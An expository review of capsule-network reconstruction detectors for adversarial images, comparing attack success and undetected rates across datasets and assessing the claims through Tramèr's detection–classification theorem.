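On MNIST, FGSM fools the capsule network 11% of the time and PGD 99%, a gap typical of gradient masking. The detector catches every PGD image, but it also does so with the convolutional networks, including the one whose decoder receives the whole layer. Perfect detection therefore doesn't require capsules or a reconstruction of one particular class, and the noise PGD adds to the image is the simpler explanation. Consistent with this, the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the change to the image, escapes detection more often than PGD in all nine comparisons.

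Qin and colleagues write that capsule models "almost always" have the lowest undetected rates. The large exception is untargeted PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where the rate is 51% for the capsule network and 24% and 34% for the convolutional networks. When PGD targeted a randomly chosen class, the capsule network had the lowest rate, at 10%, compared with 28% and 19% for the others. This is probably because an untargeted attack on the capsule network tends to end in a similar-looking class. If a shirt is misclassified as a T-shirt, the reconstruction of the T-shirt will be fairly close to the input.

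They also tested the detector on Corrupted MNIST, which contains digits altered by blur, fog, stray lines and other corruptions not designed by an attacker. The capsule network's undetected rate was at most 4.1% for every kind of corruption. It misclassified 92% of the digits with altered contrast but flagged every error, while the convolutional networks missed errors on 32.6% and 49.4% of these images. But the undetected rate doesn't count false alarms. The capsule network classified 88% of noisy digits correctly, and its undetected rate would be the same if the detector had flagged all of them.

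### Attacks that take the detector into account

A white-box attacker can also compute gradients through the decoder. Frosst and colleagues based the first such attack on BIM, and Qin and colleagues based a stronger one on PGD. Qin and colleagues' attack alternates between changing the prediction and reducing the distance between the image and its reconstruction. They tuned the balance between these goals for each network and dataset to maximize the undetected rate. The next table gives the results for untargeted attacks in the same format.

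| Dataset | Capsule | Conditional | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88.1 / 37.9 | 99.4 / 87.7 | 95.1 / 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.9 / 75.5 | 91.5 / 86.0 | 98.9 / 90.0 |
| SVHN | 98.9 / 97.5 | 99.9 / 99.5 | 100.0 / 99.9 |

The capsule network has the lowest undetected rate on all three datasets, but its detector is clearly better only on MNIST. There, 43% of the attacks that changed the capsule network's prediction escaped detection, compared with 88% and 74% for the convolutional networks. On Fashion-MNIST, the share was 89% for the capsule network and 94% and 91% for the convolutional networks. On SVHN, the capsule detector flagged only 1.4% of successful attacks, fewer than the 5% or so of clean images it flags.

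Qin and colleagues stress that this attack changes the prediction much less often than ordinary PGD. This is true on MNIST, where untargeted success fell from 99% to 88.1% and targeted success from 86% to 50.7%, but untargeted success hardly changed on the other two datasets (87% to 84.9%, and 99% to 98.9%).

With random targets, the capsule network's undetected rates were 33.7% on MNIST, 29.8% on Fashion-MNIST and 79.2% on SVHN, and the convolutional networks' rates were all between 68% and 99.3%. (The paper gives two figures for the conditional network on Fashion-MNIST, 84.4% and 72.0%. The first also appears in its appendix as the result of a different, untargeted attack, so it is probably a copying error.)

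Attacks prepared on a second copy of the network succeeded far less often. On MNIST, 2.4% of untargeted attacks fooled the capsule network undetected, compared with 24.9% and 8.9% for the two convolutional networks. But the copy used against the capsule network was also a capsule network, and in transfer tests by Gu and colleagues, perturbations made on convolutional networks fooled capsule networks much more often than perturbations made on capsule networks did.

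Some evidence suggests that reconstructing from the winning capsule alone helps. On CIFAR10, with a deeper decoder and a perturbation limit of 8/255, Qin and colleagues found that a version that gave the decoder all the capsules detected fewer attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The evidence from convolutional networks is mixed. The conditional network did better against targeted attacks, but worse against untargeted ones on MNIST (87.7% versus 70.5%).

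### Attacks on the votes

Qin and colleagues attacked the classification through the output capsules. Gu and colleagues repeated the test with the same 2017 architecture and threshold rule, but changed the prediction with Vote-Attack, which leaves out the routing. Lowering the reconstruction error still requires going through the output capsule, which the decoder takes as input. The table shows success and undetected rates under untargeted PGD.

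| Dataset | Ordinary, through output | Ordinary, through votes | Detection-aware, through output | Detection-aware, through votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 77.9 / 33.1 | 93.4 / 34.1 | 77.2 / 57.8 | 93.4 / 67.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6 / 51.4 | 94.7 / 55.3 | 89.7 / 78.2 | 95.6 / 86.1 |
| SVHN | 99.6 / 92.2 | 99.9 / 93.3 | 97.8 / 94.7 | 100 / 96.8 |

Targeting the votes raises the detection-aware attack's undetected rate from 57.8% to 67.1% on MNIST and from 78.2% to 86.1% on Fashion-MNIST. With one-step FGSM, the increase is larger, from 13.6% to 34.9% on MNIST and from 37.2% to 66.5% on Fashion-MNIST.

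Most of the gain from Vote-Attack comes from fooling the classifier more often, though Gu and colleagues present it as a way to bypass the detector. On MNIST, 75% of the successful detection-aware Caps-Attacks escaped detection, compared with 72% of the Vote-Attacks. On Fashion-MNIST the share rose slightly, from 87% to 90%, and on SVHN it stayed at 97%. So the undetected rate under Caps-Attack was low partly because the attack searched poorly for misclassified images, the same weakness that Vote-Attack exposed in networks without a detector.

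The capsule network also loses its lead over the conditional convolutional network under Vote-Attack. In the same test on Fashion-MNIST, the capsule network's undetected rate was 78.2% under Caps-Attack and 86.1% under Vote-Attack, compared with 81.2% for the conditional convolutional network. The unconditional network remained the weakest, at 92.1%.

For ordinary PGD on MNIST, Qin and colleagues found that 99% of attacks succeeded and none escaped detection, while Gu and colleagues found that 77.9% succeeded and 33.1% escaped. A smaller perturbation limit in the later test would explain both differences, since smaller perturbations change fewer predictions and add less to the reconstruction error. If so, the absence of undetected attacks in the earlier test was due more to the size of the perturbations than to the capsules.

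At least one survey misreports these attack results as a defended network's accuracy. *Learning with Capsules* describes a network trained to resist Vote-Attack that keeps "55.3% accuracy of it's 94.7% accuracy" under PGD. In the table above, these numbers are, respectively, the undetected rate and the success rate of ordinary Vote-Attack on Fashion-MNIST.

### Images that come to resemble the target class

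Qin and colleagues respond to the high undetected rates by arguing that the detector may be right to accept some of the attacked images. They attacked SVHN images with 0 as the target class and examined a random sample of the successful attacks that went undetected. Many of those made on the capsule network looked like 0s, which rarely happened with the convolutional networks. The researchers consider an image that looks like a 0 no longer adversarial, so a detector that accepts it is "arguably behaving correctly". On Fashion-MNIST, attacks on the capsule network also succeeded mainly between classes that look alike, while the pair of classes mattered much less for the convolutional networks.

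Frosst and colleagues had made the same argument in 2018 from weaker evidence. Their images came from 100 steps of size 0.01, and in their ordinary attack the limit on how much a pixel could change grew with the number of steps. If the same rule applied to these images, a pixel could go from black to white, so it isn't surprising that one digit could turn into another. The SVHN images of Qin and colleagues are stronger evidence because no pixel changed by more than 25/255, or about 0.1.

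Some of the resemblance comes from the attack, which can reduce the distance between an image and a drawing of a 0 by moving the pixels towards the drawing. But the same attack seldom produced this resemblance against the conditional convolutional network, so the capsule network must also contribute to it.

The reply is right in principle, because a perturbation limit doesn't guarantee that the true class stays the same. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to turn MNIST digits into other digits within a fixed limit and had 40 people label the results. At a limit of 0.3, people's labels changed for 21% of the digits altered by an automated method and 26% of those edited by hand. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

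The detection-aware attack on the capsule network had an undetected rate of 37.9% at 0.3. If this attack, which isn't designed to change the digit people see, does so no more often than deliberate hand edits, at least 31% of the undetected images still show the original digit or no clear digit. This is a rough comparison because the hand edits covered only 50 images, and the jump at 0.4 suggests that digits become easy to change close to 0.3.

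The follow-up paper *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) turned the reply into a goal of forcing the attacker to produce an image that really looks like the target class. It reports a study in which people labelled the attack images, and the undetected ones often resembled the target class. This is more direct evidence for the reply than a printed sample of images, though some undetected images may still have shown the original class.

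Vote-Attack's extra undetected images would not count as failures of the network if the attack had gained them by changing the pictures more. But Gu and colleagues found no obvious visual difference between the SVHN images from the two attacks. In both sets, some images have turned into a 0 and others have not, typically those with large digits or thin strokes. The reply that undetected images have really changed class therefore seems to apply about equally to both attacks, which lowers both undetected rates without removing the gap. For example, if a third of the undetected Fashion-MNIST images from each attack had really changed class, the rates would fall to 52% and 57%.

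This evidence is weakest for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where Vote-Attack raised the undetected rate by more than the 2 points it did on SVHN. Gu and colleagues compared the images by eye. They also cite the similar sizes of the perturbations, but they measured those on CIFAR10 and SVHN, using the networks built on ResNet18.

### Complex images and later detectors

Qin and colleagues admit that the method uses Euclidean distance as a stand-in for visual similarity, and that this works less well for colour images such as SVHN. Two photographs can show the same thing and still differ greatly pixel by pixel. The threshold θ adds to the problem because it is set from the errors on clean images. If the decoder reconstructs those images poorly, θ is high, and an attack can produce a larger error without being detected.

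The second limit they admit is more basic. The decoder has to redraw the entire picture from a description of one object. This works for a digit on a black background, but they say the approach "seems misguided" for ImageNet photographs, which also contain backgrounds and other objects. The better similarity measure they suggest for the first problem would not solve this one.

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* strengthens the defence by combining three detection mechanisms. It reports state-of-the-art detection of standard attacks and of attacks designed to evade the defence.

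*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) applies the same test without capsules. It pairs an ordinary classifier with a separate generative network, a conditional variational autoencoder, which redraws the image as a member of the predicted class. A large reconstruction error again signals an attack.

### Is detection really easier?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that works up to a perturbation size ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier uses the label predicted for it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts and uses that image's label. When an attacked image is at most ε/2 from the original, such an image exists, because the original is within range and the detector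 accepts it. Any image the search finds is within ε of the original, where a working detector accepts only correctly classified images. The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it needs no extra training data.

The theorem gives a quick way to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors, none based on capsules, and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known. The main reason was that most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

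The capsule detector passes this check. On MNIST, at a limit of 0.3, its false alarms (5%), errors on clean images (0.6%) and undetected rate under the detection-aware attack (37.9%) add up to 43.5%, so at least 56.5% of images are safe. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier with 56.5% robust accuracy at 0.15 exists. Tramèr lists a classifier, trained on adversarial images, that reaches 94% at 0.25, so the capsule result is plausible but not especially good.

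The same calculation would have given 94.4% for ordinary PGD. That figure also passes the check, but the detection-aware attack then showed that it was far too high. The check can expose only implausibly good claims, so finding other false claims requires stronger attacks.
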